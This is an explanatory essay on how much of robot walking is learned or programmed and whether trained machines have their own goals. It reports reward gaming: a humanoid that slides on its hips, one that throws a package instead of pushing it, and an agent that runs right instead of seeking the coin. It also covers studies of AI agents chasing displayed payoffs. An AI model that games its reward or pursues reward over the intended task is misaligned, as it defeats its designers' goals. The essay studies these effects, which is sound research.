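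The damping shows most clearly that the researchers still had to judge which behaviour they wanted, even though they did not have to select variables for the reward. Spinning and thrashing were valid ways to earn the reward, but the researchers considered them undesirable and changed the bodies' physics to discourage them.

People may again have to choose the variables on a physical robot, because a robot can't measure its full state. A program would have to estimate F from whichever sensors people had installed, and an instability that those sensors couldn't detect would earn no reward.

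## Which parts of learned walking are still programmed

People write the program that trains a walking robot, and they usually choose its body, sensors and reward as well. A robot that learns to walk can therefore seem to be doing only what people programmed it to do.

Ada Lovelace made the best-known version of this claim in the 1840s, in notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She wrote that the engine could not originate anything but could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". She thought it could still solve a formula that nobody had worked out before, as long as someone knew the series of operations.

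The people who write a scripted controller know the operations that produce each step, even if they have never calculated the joint angles. Someone who trains a policy instead knows the operations that change it, but not which calculations inside the finished network will produce a step.

### Turing's reply

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) disputed the claim that a machine can never take people by surprise. Machines often surprised him, he wrote, because he had not worked out everything that followed from his own instructions. He thought people who made the claim mistakenly assumed that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows all its consequences.

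Surprising behavior is weak evidence that a machine has learned something. Coleman and Ruina's two-legged toy had no program, yet it walked stably when their simulations had not predicted that it would. Turing expected his critics to reply that the machine deserves no credit for such surprises.

His discussion of learning machines is more useful here. He proposed building a simple "child machine" and teaching it partly through rewards and punishments, so that whatever happened shortly before a reward became more likely to happen again. A policy-gradient program works in much the same way. (Turing did not expect his machine to walk. Since it would have no legs, he noted, nobody could ask it to go out and fill the coal scuttle.)

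Turing also asked how learning can change a machine's rules if those rules describe everything it will ever do. He answered that learning changes only the less basic rules, which hold for a limited time. In a walking robot, the formula for updating the policy stays the same throughout training, while the numbers in the policy network change. Turing added that the machine's teacher would often know little about what was going on inside it, so he found it strange to say that the machine can do only what people know how to order it to do.

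Lovelace's claim is therefore true of the training program, but not of the finished policy if knowing how to order a step means being able to write down the calculations that produce it. People may still have determined much of the gait indirectly, through the reward and whatever else they supply.

### What people supply and what training adds

The table compares three systems from earlier experiments: the STRIDE humanoids, the curious humanoid and the ANYmal robot that learned a range of skills. People supplied the parts in the first six rows, and training produced the behaviour in the last three.

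| Part | Speed reward (G1 and T1) | Curiosity (OP3) | Skill discovery (ANYmal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body | Humanoid with stiff joints | Humanoid with 20 joints | Four-legged robot |
| Sensor readings | Joints, acceleration, rotation and tilt | Joints, acceleration, rotation and tilt, but not position | Readings that include position |
| Joint control | Target angles for 12 leg joints | Smoothed motor commands | Reward terms for smooth commands and a near-standing pose |
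| Reward | Reaching and holding a forward speed, plus regularisation terms | Errors in the program's own predictions | Matching the skill vector, plus regularisation terms |
| End of an attempt | A fall, or 12 seconds | A tilt of more than 15 degrees, or 10 seconds | The body touching the ground, in a reduced version |
| Learning program | Trains a policy and a critic | Also trains a forward model | Also trains an encoder |
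| Timing and coordination | A steady walk | Small steps, then larger ones with arm swings | Movement at a range of speeds |
| Direction | Forward, as commanded | Varies without a command | Depends on the skill vector |
| Balance | Walks without falling | Stands on one foot and catches itself | Slows down and stops at a target |

The systems differ most in their rewards, but nobody programmed the order of leg movements for any of the robots. Groth and colleagues also saw the OP3 use stumbling reflexes later in training, although its reward didn't specify how to recover from a stumble.

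Joint control is easy to overlook because training doesn't change it. Xing, Ree and Plancher (2026), in *MPC-Injection*, trained a policy for the four-legged Unitree Go2 that chooses how far each joint's target should be from a standing pose. A fixed formula then calculates the torque:

torque = K_p · (target angle − actual angle) − K_d · joint speed

The first term pulls the joint towards its target like a spring, with strength K_p, and the second slows the joint down, with strength K_d. If the policy outputs zero for every joint, the formula pulls the legs towards a standing pose that people chose, so even an untrained robot has some help with standing.

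This kind of controller also makes many of the moment-to-moment adjustments. In Crowley, Cole and colleagues' simulations of the two-legged robot Cassie (*Evaluating Robots Like Human Infants*, 2025), the policy set new targets 50 times a second, while the joint controller updated the torques 2,000 times a second, or 40 times for each command from the policy.

People also decide how each attempt starts and ends. *Robust Humanoid Walking on Compliant and Uneven Terrain with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a humanoid that starts in a half-sitting posture, in which it can stay upright if undisturbed. The attempt ends if the main body drops to less than 60 centimetres above the lowest foot contact, or if parts of the robot collide. Ending the attempt early keeps the robot from spending training time in positions it can't recover from.

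In some systems, people program the requirement to stay upright into the rule for ending an attempt. *MIMIC-MJX* (2025) gives a simulated animal a reward of 1 for moving at a target speed. The reward falls steadily to 0 at a standstill and at twice the target speed, so if the target is 0.5 metres per second, moving at 0.4 earns 0.8. The reward has no term for posture, but an attempt ends if the torso drops below 3 centimetres or tilts more than 60 degrees.

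The contribution of training is easiest to see when the same program runs on different ground. On solid ground, the A1 that Smith and colleagues trained at first shuffled slowly backwards. It was inching forward after 5 minutes and taking large but unsteady steps after 10. By 15 minutes, it had settled on more cautious steps that kept it balanced. It also learned to handle fabric and mulch, though nobody had written a rule for either. On a fabric-covered surface, its feet kept catching until it learned to walk without dragging the fabric. On a thick layer of wood mulch, its early movements dug it into the ground, and it learned to kick up its front feet and pull itself through.

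### A humanoid that moved on its hips

Researchers can find out how much a supplied part matters by removing it. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects accounts of AI systems that surprised their developers. In one, a simulated humanoid has to move forward as fast as possible. An attempt normally ends when its torso drops below a set height, but Batra and colleagues removed this limit.

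Batra and colleagues wanted to find many different gaits, not just the fastest. Their program searched for gaits that differed in how much of the time each foot spent on the ground, from 0 (never) to 1 (always). They had assumed that 0 was impossible. Without the height limit, the humanoid immediately fell over and learned to push itself along with its hips, holding its torso and hands in the air, and the value for each foot was close to 0.

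Batra and colleagues had removed the height limit to see what the program would find, and the humanoid broke none of the remaining rules. Dharna and colleagues nevertheless class the humanoid's behavior as exploiting a weakness in the environment. The experiment shows that "walk forward" normally includes a requirement to stay upright, which here came from the height limit.

The limit also makes learning easier. Suppose a humanoid walks well for ten seconds, then falls and thrashes. Unless the attempt ends at the fall, the points it loses for wasted effort count against the good early steps. Removing the limit therefore affects both which movements are allowed and how well the program learns.

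Dharna and colleagues mention a similar solution from another search, in which a six-legged robot turned upside down and moved quickly without its feet touching the ground. Karl Sims dealt with a related problem in *Evolving Virtual Creatures* (1994), where a program evolved both the shapes of simulated bodies and their controllers. When the program scored bodies by their speed on land, a body could score well by falling over. Sims therefore let each body settle to a stable height before scoring began.

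Researchers can also change the simulated body, as Shah and colleagues did when they added joint damping to discourage thrashing. Other programmed parts matter less. ANYmal could travel without most of its regularisation terms, and the STRIDE humanoids learned about as quickly without a preset rhythm as with one.

A rule can be essential for walking without describing a gait. A minimum torso height prevents a humanoid from sliding on its hips but allows it to walk, run or hop. The humanoid still has to learn one of these gaits and the leg movements it requires through training.

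### One reward, several gaits

People can also give a policy a particular gait without describing it in the reward. Xing, Ree and Plancher first trained a simulated two-legged walker with a reward that depended only on speed:

r = (5 · clip(v / v*, 0, 1) + 1) / 6

Here v is the torso's speed and v* is the commanded speed. The clip function keeps their ratio between 0 and 1, so standing still earns 0.17, and any movement at the commanded speed or faster earns 1. The walker learned to drag its torso along the ground. A Go2 with a similarly simple reward learned to vibrate its legs and scored about as well as a Go2 that trotted.

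Xing and colleagues then used a scripted controller, which repeatedly planned the robot's movements a short time ahead. For the Go2, people had programmed this controller to trot at two cycles a second and lift each foot 6.5 centimetres. The researchers recorded the trot and added it to the replay buffer, where it made up a quarter of the stored transitions.

The reward stayed the same and had no term for copying the recorded commands, but the program now trained the policy and the critic partly on situations that arise during a trot. All five training runs produced a trot. When the researchers replaced the recordings with ones of a bounding robot, the Go2 learned to bound.

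| Training set-up for the Go2 | Reward terms | How people specified the gait | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple reward | 2 | They didn't | Vibrating legs and irregular steps |
| Simple reward with recorded trot | 2 | In the scripted controller | Trot |
| Simple reward with recorded bound | 2 | In the scripted controller | Bound |
| Detailed reward | 21 | In a schedule of foot contacts | Stable gait with fairly hard footfalls |

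The detailed reward includes a schedule for a trot. It divides time into cycles of 0.52 seconds and specifies when each foot should be on the ground, with diagonal pairs together. The score for following this schedule is:

r = 2 · (m / 4 − 1/2), or 0 if this is negative

Here m is the number of feet that match the schedule at that moment. After weighting, the term adds 1.35 points if all four match, about 0.68 if three match, and nothing if two or fewer do. The formula specifies the intended order of the steps, but the policy still has to learn the joint movements.

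The recordings worked only in moderate amounts. When they made up half or more of the stored data, the two-legged walker did not develop a regular gait. Xing and colleagues attribute this to training on too many situations that the policy could not reliably reach by itself. They also acknowledge that their method moves the work of specifying behaviour to the scripted controller rather than eliminating it.

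Even with a recorded trot, the policy had to learn how to respond to disturbances, and neither term of its reward described how to recover from a push. In simulation, the Go2 recovered from all 20 sideways pushes of 0.5 metres per second, 12 of 20 at 1 metre per second, and none at 1.5.

### When a program writes the reward

People sometimes let the program set part of the reward. *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025) describes a legged robot whose program adjusted the weights of its reward terms as it learned on hardware. After about 10 minutes, the robot moved forward at 0.1 metres per second and tilted less than 3 degrees. Much later in training, it began to rock in both directions, but it returned to a stable gait as the program rebalanced the reward for speed against the penalties. The robot had a 15-kilogram support frame on wheels, with slack safety ropes, and a person turned it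 around near the edges of the test area.

A language model can write the entire reward. In Eureka, a system from 2023, a language model wrote several reward functions as code. Eureka trained a policy with each one, selected the best, and gave the model numerical results to help it write improved versions. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues note in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that such rewards matched or beat those written by experts on standard walking and object-handling tasks.

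Numerical results may not show how a robot completed a task. In one test, a simulated humanoid had to walk to a package, stand behind it and push it to a target. The humanoid trained with Eureka's reward threw the package to the target instead.

Lee and colleagues therefore designed a system, RDA, that uses a model able to interpret images as well as text. They used GPT-5. The model first divides a written instruction into subtasks and writes several reward functions, eight for each humanoid task. RDA then repeats these steps five times:

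1. It trains a policy with each reward function and records the robot's movements.
2. The model examines the recordings and scores each subtask as a success, a partial success or a failure, with reasons.
3. The program selects the reward function with the best average score.
4. The model uses its notes to revise the subtasks and write new versions of the reward.

In the package task, one early reward led the humanoid to lean on the package with its torso. The model's output described the hands as barely touching the package, and its revised reward multiplied the reward for moving the package by the smaller of two contact scores, one for each hand, so pushing with only one hand earned nothing.

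The humanoid soon delivered the package in every test, but at first it scored only 0.30 out of 1 for following the instruction. Further revisions raised this to 0.68. Across four humanoid tasks, the average score for following instructions was 0.70 with RDA, 0.47 with Eureka and 0.25 with rewards written by people. The humanoids completed the tasks 42% of the time with RDA, slightly more with Eureka and 8% with human-written rewards. Another language model gave the scores for following instructions, so they depend on that model's judgement.

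People still supplied the simulator, the robot's body, the learning algorithm and the test for success. For the humanoid tasks, Lee and colleagues also wrote prompts telling the model to look for unnatural behaviour, such as crawling instead of walking. Other researchers discourage crawling by setting a minimum torso height, but Lee and colleagues used a sentence in English. The model then wrote the code to implement such preferences, and it could add reward terms that no person had thought of.

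### Foals, infants and Cassie

Animals learn to walk without anyone writing a reward for them, but they inherit a great deal. A foal usually stands and walks within hours of birth, which leaves little time for trial and error. Circuits that coordinate its legs develop before birth. Human infants usually take about a year to start walking and then practise for months, but they inherit such circuits too. A newborn held upright with its feet on a surface makes stepping movements, although it can't yet balance or support its own weight.

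Adolph and colleagues (2012), in *How Do You Learn to Walk?*, observed infants aged 12 to 19 months during free play. The infants averaged 2,368 steps and 17 falls an hour. The STRIDE humanoids fell about 2,000 times an hour until they could walk. But the infants had already spent months learning to sit, crawl and stand, while the humanoids started with random commands.

Turing compared the initial design of a learning machine to an animal's hereditary material, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. He expected experimenters to work faster than evolution because they could identify a weakness and think of a fix. Researchers often develop walking robots this way. Haarnoja and colleagues added penalties for movements that often made Minitaur fail, and Smith and colleagues changed the A1's default pose after early trials. Published training times, such as the A1's 20 minutes,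 exclude this earlier trial and error by people.

Crowley and colleagues, including Adolph, compared infants with a robot more directly by testing a simulated Cassie on obstacles that psychologists use with infants: slopes, drop-offs, gaps and narrow bridges. Infants who have just started walking will step over the edge of a drop too high for them to walk down, so an experimenter has to catch them. After several months of everyday walking, infants slow down and shorten their steps before they reach an obstacle, even a kind they have never practised on.

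People specified much of Cassie's gait. A clock signal set the rhythm of its steps, and Cassie earned rewards for following the clock, obeying speed and direction commands, and using little torque. One policy had learned to walk on flat ground without information about the terrain. A second policy used a map of the ground ahead to correct the first policy's commands and adjust the clock. Crowley and colleagues trained this second policy on different mixtures of terrain, then ran 5,050 trials on each obstacle.

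Cassie did best on an obstacle when it had trained only on that obstacle. Training on all four produced worse results, even though it gave Cassie more practice on each one (27,500 rounds instead of 20,000). Cassie learned to prepare for some obstacles by adjusting where it placed its feet. With most training mixtures, its last step before a low drop landed about 15 centimetres from the edge, compared with about 8 for higher drops. But it hardly slowed down as it approached, with its speed falling only from about 0.83 metres per second for the easiest obstacles to 0.76 for those of medium difficulty.

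The speed command may explain why. Most of the obstacle training used a fixed command of 0.8 metres per second, so Cassie lost reward by slowing down and would learn to do so only if the benefit outweighed the loss. Crowley and colleagues also suspect that infants have more powerful ways of learning, because infants can apply everyday experience to unfamiliar obstacles. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but relaxing the speed command in future experiments, as Crowley and colleagues suggest, could help.

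### What "learned" and "programmed" describe

People specify the programmed parts of walking before training, including the rules for changing the policy. The learned parts are the changes that training makes to the policy, and the movements that result. Every robot in these experiments has both, so the words "programmed" and "learned" are more informative when applied to particular features of a gait than to a whole robot.

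One way to classify a feature is to ask whether someone could have predicted it from everything people supplied. For the Go2 with the detailed reward, a reader could predict that diagonal legs would step together, so people programmed the order of its steps. The reader could not predict the torques, which depend on what the policy learned. For the Go2 with the recorded trot, the reader would also need the recordings to predict the order of steps, because the reward doesn't mention a gait.

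The walk, trot and bounce of the robot that Fu and colleagues trained are clearer cases of learned gaits, because the reward formula did not specify an order of steps.

MiNI-Q, the smartphone-sized robot, is harder to classify because its reward includes terms about how it walks, which may make a trot likely without making it predictable.

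## Are a walking machine's goals imposed by its designers?

Fu and colleagues did not specify the walk, trot or bounce that their robot learned, but they did choose its reward. Some people would conclude that the robot was only pursuing goals that its designers had imposed on it. This conclusion combines three claims:

- Designers choose the training signal, which may be a task reward or an internal drive.
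- The trained policy pursues that signal.
- Any goal the policy has therefore belongs to the designers.

A machine trained on a reward that a person chose could learn a policy that pursues something else or has no goal at all. Even if the machine pursues exactly what the person chose, the goal might still be its own.

### LeCun and Pinker on built-in goals

The computer scientist Yann LeCun has worked out a design for machines with built-in goals. LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, proposed a machine that uses a learned model of the world to plan its actions. It tries to keep a number called the cost low, which works like a reward with the sign reversed:

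cost = intrinsic cost + critic's estimate

intrinsic cost = u₁ × drive 1 + u₂ × drive 2 + …

The intrinsic cost measures the machine's immediate "discomfort", and the critic learns to predict its future discomfort. A legged robot might have drives to stand up and walk, avoid damage, save power and explore. LeCun argues that neither learning nor outside interference must be able to change these drives, because otherwise the machine's behaviour could collapse or drift in a bad direction.

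LeCun also gives a practical reason for designers to specify goals instead of behaviour. A fixed behaviour can fail when conditions change, but a machine with a goal can look for another way to achieve it.

In LeCun's proposal, a designer writes the drives that LeCun calls intrinsic, so an internal drive is one way to impose a goal.

The machine's behaviour can change even when its drives are immutable, because a separate module adjusts the drives' weights, u, to suit the task. Suppose lying down gets a penalty of 4 from the walking drive and 1 from the power drive, while standing gets 0 and 2. With both weights at 1, the total penalty is 5 for lying down and 2 for standing, so the robot stands. If the weight on the walking drive falls to 0.1, the total for lying down drops to 1.4 while standing remains at 2, so the robot stays on the floor.

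The blog post *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026) reproduces what appears to be a more recent statement by LeCun, which recommends designing AI systems so that "they can do nothing else but fulfilling the goals we give them". In the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun says he expects people to remain in charge of AI systems that are better than them at scientific research, much as a supervisor directs a PhD student.

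The psychologist Steven Pinker reaches a similar position by a different argument. In Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots* (2018), he defines intelligence as the ability to find new means of attaining a goal, and argues that "the goals are extraneous to the intelligence". People often want to dominate rivals and amass resources because natural selection is competitive, but a designed machine could be just as clever without either goal. Pinker also expects engineers to catch mistakes, because they develop technology in small steps and test it before use.

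Walking experiments support part of Pinker's argument. The same learning program can train a robot to trot, climb or stand still, depending on the reward, so skill at controlling a body doesn't imply any particular goal. But a trained machine won't necessarily have the goal its designer intended. LeCun is recommending a way to build machines, and most walking robots are built differently.

### A reward is not the same as a designer's goal

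Designers choose the training signal for almost every learned gait. People chose the rewards for speed, curiosity and instability (F-CIP). When a language model wrote the rewards, people still supplied the test for success.

A designer's goal and a robot's reward can differ. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) treats the designer and the learning agent as separate parties, and allows the designer to observe more than the agent does. For example, a person can watch a robot's gait from across the room, while the robot has only its joint and trunk sensors. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) gives the example of a robot that learns to grasp objects. Its reward might combine the gripper's distance from the object, its contact with the object and the object's height. But the designer judges that reward by how reliably the trained robot picks things up.

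Some goals can't be turned into an ordinary reward at all. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, point out that this can happen when an agent must keep a risk below a limit. Suppose a designer wants a robot to travel as fast as possible on average, but to fall on no more than 10% of its trips. It has two gaits:

| Choice of gait | Average speed | Trips that end in a fall | Reward, if each fall costs c |
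|---|---|---|---|
| Always careful | 0.5 m/s | 0% | 0.5 |
| Always fast | 1.0 m/s | 20% | 1 − 0.2c |
| Each gait on half the trips | 0.75 m/s | 10% | 0.75 − 0.1c |

The designer would prefer the mixture, but no value of c makes it earn more reward than both other gaits. The fast gait earns the most if c is less than 2.5, and the careful gait does if c is more than 2.5. At exactly 2.5, all three earn the same, so the reward gives the robot no reason to avoid falling on 20% of its trips.

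### Why an agent that needs food should like water

A reward may work better because it differs from the designer's goal. Singh, Lewis and Barto tested this in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009) with simulated agents on a grid of 36 squares. They searched for the reward that led to the highest *fitness*, their measure of success, which they named by analogy with evolution.

Each agent lived for 75,000 time steps, with food in one corner of the grid and water in another. It gained one point of fitness for every time step in which it was not hungry, but eating relieved its hunger for only one time step. Drinking earned no fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat, and after each drink, thirst returned with a probability of 10% per time step.

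The search covered 3,240 reward functions, each of which gave a fixed reward for each combination of hunger and thirst. This was the best one:

| State of the agent | Reward |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −0.05 |
| Hungry but not thirsty | −0.01 |
| Thirsty but not hungry | 1.0 |
| Neither hungry nor thirsty | 0.5 |

The agents were hungry most of the time, so the small difference between the first two rewards mattered. It made being hungry and thirsty slightly worse than being only hungry, and the agents learned to go back and forth between the food and the water. Every reward function that beat the best one based only on food also penalized thirst. If the penalty was too large, the agents spent so much time avoiding thirst that they didn't eat enough.

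In one version of the two-box experiment that Barto and colleagues had described, Singh and colleagues made food appear only in the second half of each agent's life. Under the best reward, the agents learned to open the boxes during the first 10,000 time steps, when doing so did not increase their fitness, and could then eat as soon as food appeared. Singh and colleagues compare this early behaviour to play and suggest that evolution made play and exploration enjoyable because they helped animals reproduce.

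A walking robot can also benefit from a drive that is not its designers' goal. Montúfar and colleagues wanted their six-legged robot to move fast, and it reached its highest speeds when a quarter of the weight in its reward was on predictive information.

### Whether an inherited drive can be one's own

Human hunger exists because it helped earlier generations survive and reproduce. People still regard the wish to eat as their own, and many enjoy food without caring whether it helps them have children. If a goal belonged to the process that produced it, people would have no goals of their own. So a machine's goals don't belong to its designer just because the designer chose its reward.

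Baldassarre takes the comparison with evolution further. Users are more likely to keep and copy robots that accomplish their goals, so the features of those robots tend to reappear in later ones, roughly as useful traits spread among animals.

The comparison with evolution has limits, though. Hunger can't belong to evolution instead of the animal, because evolution has no intentions. A robot's designers do have intentions, and they can also see what a reward leads to and rewrite it, as Haarnoja and colleagues did when Minitaur kept falling.

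Hamidi and Deacon argue that a machine with an engineer's reward has no standards of success and failure of its own. In their view, adding curiosity or empowerment doesn't help, because it only replaces one human-designed objective with another. They also don't think evolution fully explains where an animal's goals come from, because rewards depend on bodily needs, which depend on evolution, and evolution can begin only once something maintains and copies itself.

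For Hamidi and Deacon, a thing has its own standards when its activity keeps it in existence. Their simplest example is a hypothetical set of molecules, some of which speed up each other's production and in the process make material for a shell that keeps them together. If the shell breaks, the same reactions can rebuild it. The structure can therefore succeed or fail at continuing to exist, whatever an observer thinks of it.

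A walking robot does not maintain itself in this way. Engineers build, charge and repair it, and its walking usually doesn't help with any of this. This dependence is a better reason to deny that the robot's goals are its own than the fact that someone chose its reward. People bred sheepdogs to herd, but the urge to herd is still the dog's. The dog eats, heals and keeps itself alive, so it passes Hamidi and Deacon's test even though people influenced its drives.

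Hamidi and Deacon's test may be too strict for some purposes. A chess program doesn't keep itself in existence, yet people naturally say it is trying to win. In this weaker sense, a machine has a goal if it selects its actions because of the end they lead to, and their argument doesn't rule out such goals.

Some researchers have tried to avoid choosing the reward directly. In *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024), simulated agents inherit a reward function from a parent and learn from it as they hunt for food. Each agent's age and energy affect whether it dies or reproduces, and no central program ranks the agents. Reward functions that help agents survive and reproduce should therefore spread. The researchers still wrote the rules for birth and death, but they did not decide how rewarding food should be.

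### Does a trained policy pursue its reward?

In a policy-gradient program, the reward affects how much more or less likely each recorded action becomes. The policy typically receives sensor readings and a command, but not the reward. Once training ends, researchers can run the policy on a robot without the reward function.

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that agents trained with rewards will not come to value reward for its own sake. For example, a reward for picking up rubbish strengthens the computations that led the agent to recognise rubbish, approach it and put it away. The agent does not learn from the reward how good a tidy room is. What the agent ends up pursuing depends on which computations training has strengthened.

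The curious humanoid kept changing its behaviour during training as familiar movements earned less reward, but a saved copy of its policy no longer changes. If the copy walks, it will keep walking however predictable walking has become. The search for surprising movements depends on the whole training program, so a saved policy doesn't continue it alone.

Turner later clarified that the essay's argument was limited to model-free policy-gradient methods, such as PPO, which don't predict the consequences of actions. The discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target* quotes this clarification and includes a reply that people do predict consequences when they make important decisions, and that any highly capable AI system probably will too. According to the reply, such a system will pursue reward unless its designers take great care to prevent it.

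LeCun's proposed machine belongs in this second category. It would look for a sequence of actions with a low predicted cost, carry out the first part and then plan again, much as Shah and Tiomkin's planning program did with CIP, their measure of instability. Both programs use their drive every time they plan a move, so it is reasonable to say that they pursue it. When Shah and colleagues later trained a policy with PPO, the policy no longer had to calculate the reward to choose an action, though it did receive S, one of the quantities in the reward formula. The claim that a machine pursues its drive is therefore much stronger for the planner than for the policy, although the two drives are closely related.

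Even LeCun's machine would not always plan. LeCun suggests that it could train a faster policy to copy its planned actions, and then use that policy directly. The machine has only one model of the world, so it can plan for only one task at a time, but it could run several trained policies at once. A robot that had learned to walk this way could walk without using its cost module or its model of the world.

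### Tests with visible rewards

Some trained agents do pursue a signal that resembles reward. In *Greed Is Learned*, Che and Wu (2026) studied agents that can see a measure of their own payoff, such as a balance or a score. They found that reinforcement learning can lead an agent to chase the displayed payoff at the expense of its real task, even in kinds of task it was not trained on.

This is strong evidence that trained agents sometimes seek reward. It is also compatible with the mechanism Turner describes, because the agent could see the payoff, so training could strengthen computations that depended on it. A typical walking policy's sensor readings don't include the payoff.

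Agents with different aims can behave in the same way, so it is often difficult to tell whether an agent is seeking reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, approach this problem by giving AI models contrasting beliefs. A model that seeks reward should change its behaviour when its beliefs about what earns reward change. A policy that turns joint readings into motor commands has no obvious beliefs of this kind.

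An agent might also treat reward as evidence. In slides from 2026, de Font Reaulx describes an agent that pursues some underlying value and uses rewards to learn what that value is. Other information can then change what it wants. A person who wants a doughnut may want it less after reading that it contains 600 calories, even if they have never had a bad experience with doughnuts. The walking policies described so far don't reason about what is valuable, but a change like this in a machine would be good evidence that it had a goal.

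### The agent that ran past the coin

An agent can also learn to pursue something that is neither its reward nor its designer's goal, which researchers call *goal misgeneralisation*. In a well-known example from Langosco and colleagues (2022), an agent in a video game received a reward for collecting a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. According to Højmark and colleagues, the agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin.

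The reward could not have prevented this. Suppose an agent plays 100 levels and earns 1 point for each coin. If the coin is always at the right-hand end, an agent that runs right scores 100, and so does one that looks for the coin, so training doesn't push the agent towards either behaviour. If the designers move the coin away from the agent's usual path in five of the levels, running right scores only 95 and looking for the coin still scores 100, so the reward slightly favours looking for the coin.

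A walking robot's training can leave its goal ambiguous. Bohlinger and Peters always commanded their STRIDE humanoids to walk forward at 0.5 metres per second. A policy that followed the command would have earned the same reward as one that ignored it and always walked at that speed. Commanding the robot to stop could distinguish the two. If it kept walking steadily, it would have learned to walk at a fixed speed. If it fell over, its goal would remain unclear, because it might have tried to stop without having learned how.

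Goal misgeneralisation requires the agent to remain competent. The simulated Go2 that slowed down in shoes had lost some of its skill but showed no sign of pursuing a different goal.

A machine that exploits a loophole in its reward is still following that reward. The humanoid that slid along on its hips did this, since its reward favoured forward movement by any means. The walking experiments contain many such loopholes, but no clear case of a robot that skilfully pursued something its reward had not favoured.

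### Agents that choose their own goals

Designers may impose less on a machine if it chooses its own goals, an approach that Colas and colleagues discussed in 2022. Hamidi and Deacon cite AMIGo, a system in which one program, the "teacher", invents a series of goals for another, the "student".

A robot can also choose which skill to practise by measuring how quickly it is improving at each one, as Baldassarre explains. Suppose its success rate has recently risen from 20% to 50% for turning but stayed at 95% for walking forward. The robot practises turning until it stops improving, then moves on to something else.

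Nobody has to decide that this robot should practise turning, but a person wrote the rule it uses to choose what to practise, so Hamidi and Deacon's objection still applies. The designer's influence is less specific, though, because the same rule could lead one robot to practise turning and another to practise climbing, depending on their bodies and surroundings.

The skill-discovery experiments only partly let robots set their own goals. ANYmal's program drew skill vectors at random during training, and people chose the robot's targets afterwards. The AIBO robot dog came closer because its program chose actions by how much it predicted the robot would learn from them, but did not set a future state for the robot to reach.

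### What would count as evidence of a goal

An agent can appear to have a goal that its reward does not specify. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested their drive for varied actions in a simulated arena with four rooms and a food source in each. The agent used one unit of energy per time step and could store up to 100. It explored all four rooms, but when its energy was low, it went to the food with little or no variation. An agent rewarded for food spent most of its time near a single source, while one that moved at random ran out of energy before exploring much of the arena.

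The exploring agent needed food to keep moving, so its behaviour made sense. But its policy was a fixed set of probabilities, one for each movement in every combination of location and energy. If someone moved the food without recalculating the policy, a hungry agent would still go to the corner where the food used to be. An observer couldn't discover this by watching the agent only in the original arena.

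Testing whether an agent can reach the same end by new means would give better evidence. Recovering from a disturbance is not enough, because McGeer's passive walker returns to its usual speed after a small disturbance and has neither a controller nor a goal. A more demanding test would be to disable one of a robot's legs and see whether it finds another way to reach its destination without further training. The Go2 in shoes had to be trained again with rewards to recover most of its speed.

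Another sign of a goal is that the agent continues to pursue it when the reward is gone. This is also weak evidence by itself. Trained walking policies keep working without a reward, but so would a scripted controller. Persistence is stronger evidence if the agent also changes its methods when the old ones stop working.

Researchers could also look inside the machine for a representation of its goal. To show that the representation matters, they would have to change it and find that the robot pursued a different goal. This is easy with ANYmal, because its program calculates a skill vector from the target position, and a new target sends the robot somewhere else. But people supplied both ANYmal's target and the method of representing it.

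The table applies these tests to three of the systems:

| Evidence | Policy that follows a speed command | Saved walking policy from the curious humanoid | Planning program with CIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds new means to the same end | Adjusts to small disturbances, but may need more training after a large change | Unknown, as it has no specified end | Searches for a suitable sequence of actions before each move |
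| Continues without the training signal | Yes | Yes | No, because it uses CIP to choose its actions |
| Represents an end | Receives the commanded speed | Receives no target | Predicts future states and scores them |

The speed-following policy may be just a reactive controller, which turns sensor readings into motor commands without planning. The commanded speed is the closest thing it has to a goal, much like the temperature setting on a thermostat. If this counts as a goal, it belongs to the operator because the operator can change it at any time, not because of the reward the designers chose.

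Groth and colleagues gave their humanoid curiosity and a rule against tilting too far, but no reward for walking. These choices influenced what it learned but did not impose a goal of walking. There is also no evidence that the humanoid had that goal, and nothing in its inputs represented a place to go, so it is premature to ask whose goal it was.

Of these systems, the planning program best fits the view that designers impose a machine's goals. Shah and Tiomkin chose its drive, and the program uses that drive whenever it acts and can search for new ways to satisfy it. But the program only made simulated bodies stand up. To produce running and hopping, Shah and colleagues used trained policies instead. The evidence that a machine pursues a goal its designers chose is therefore stronger for standing than for walking.
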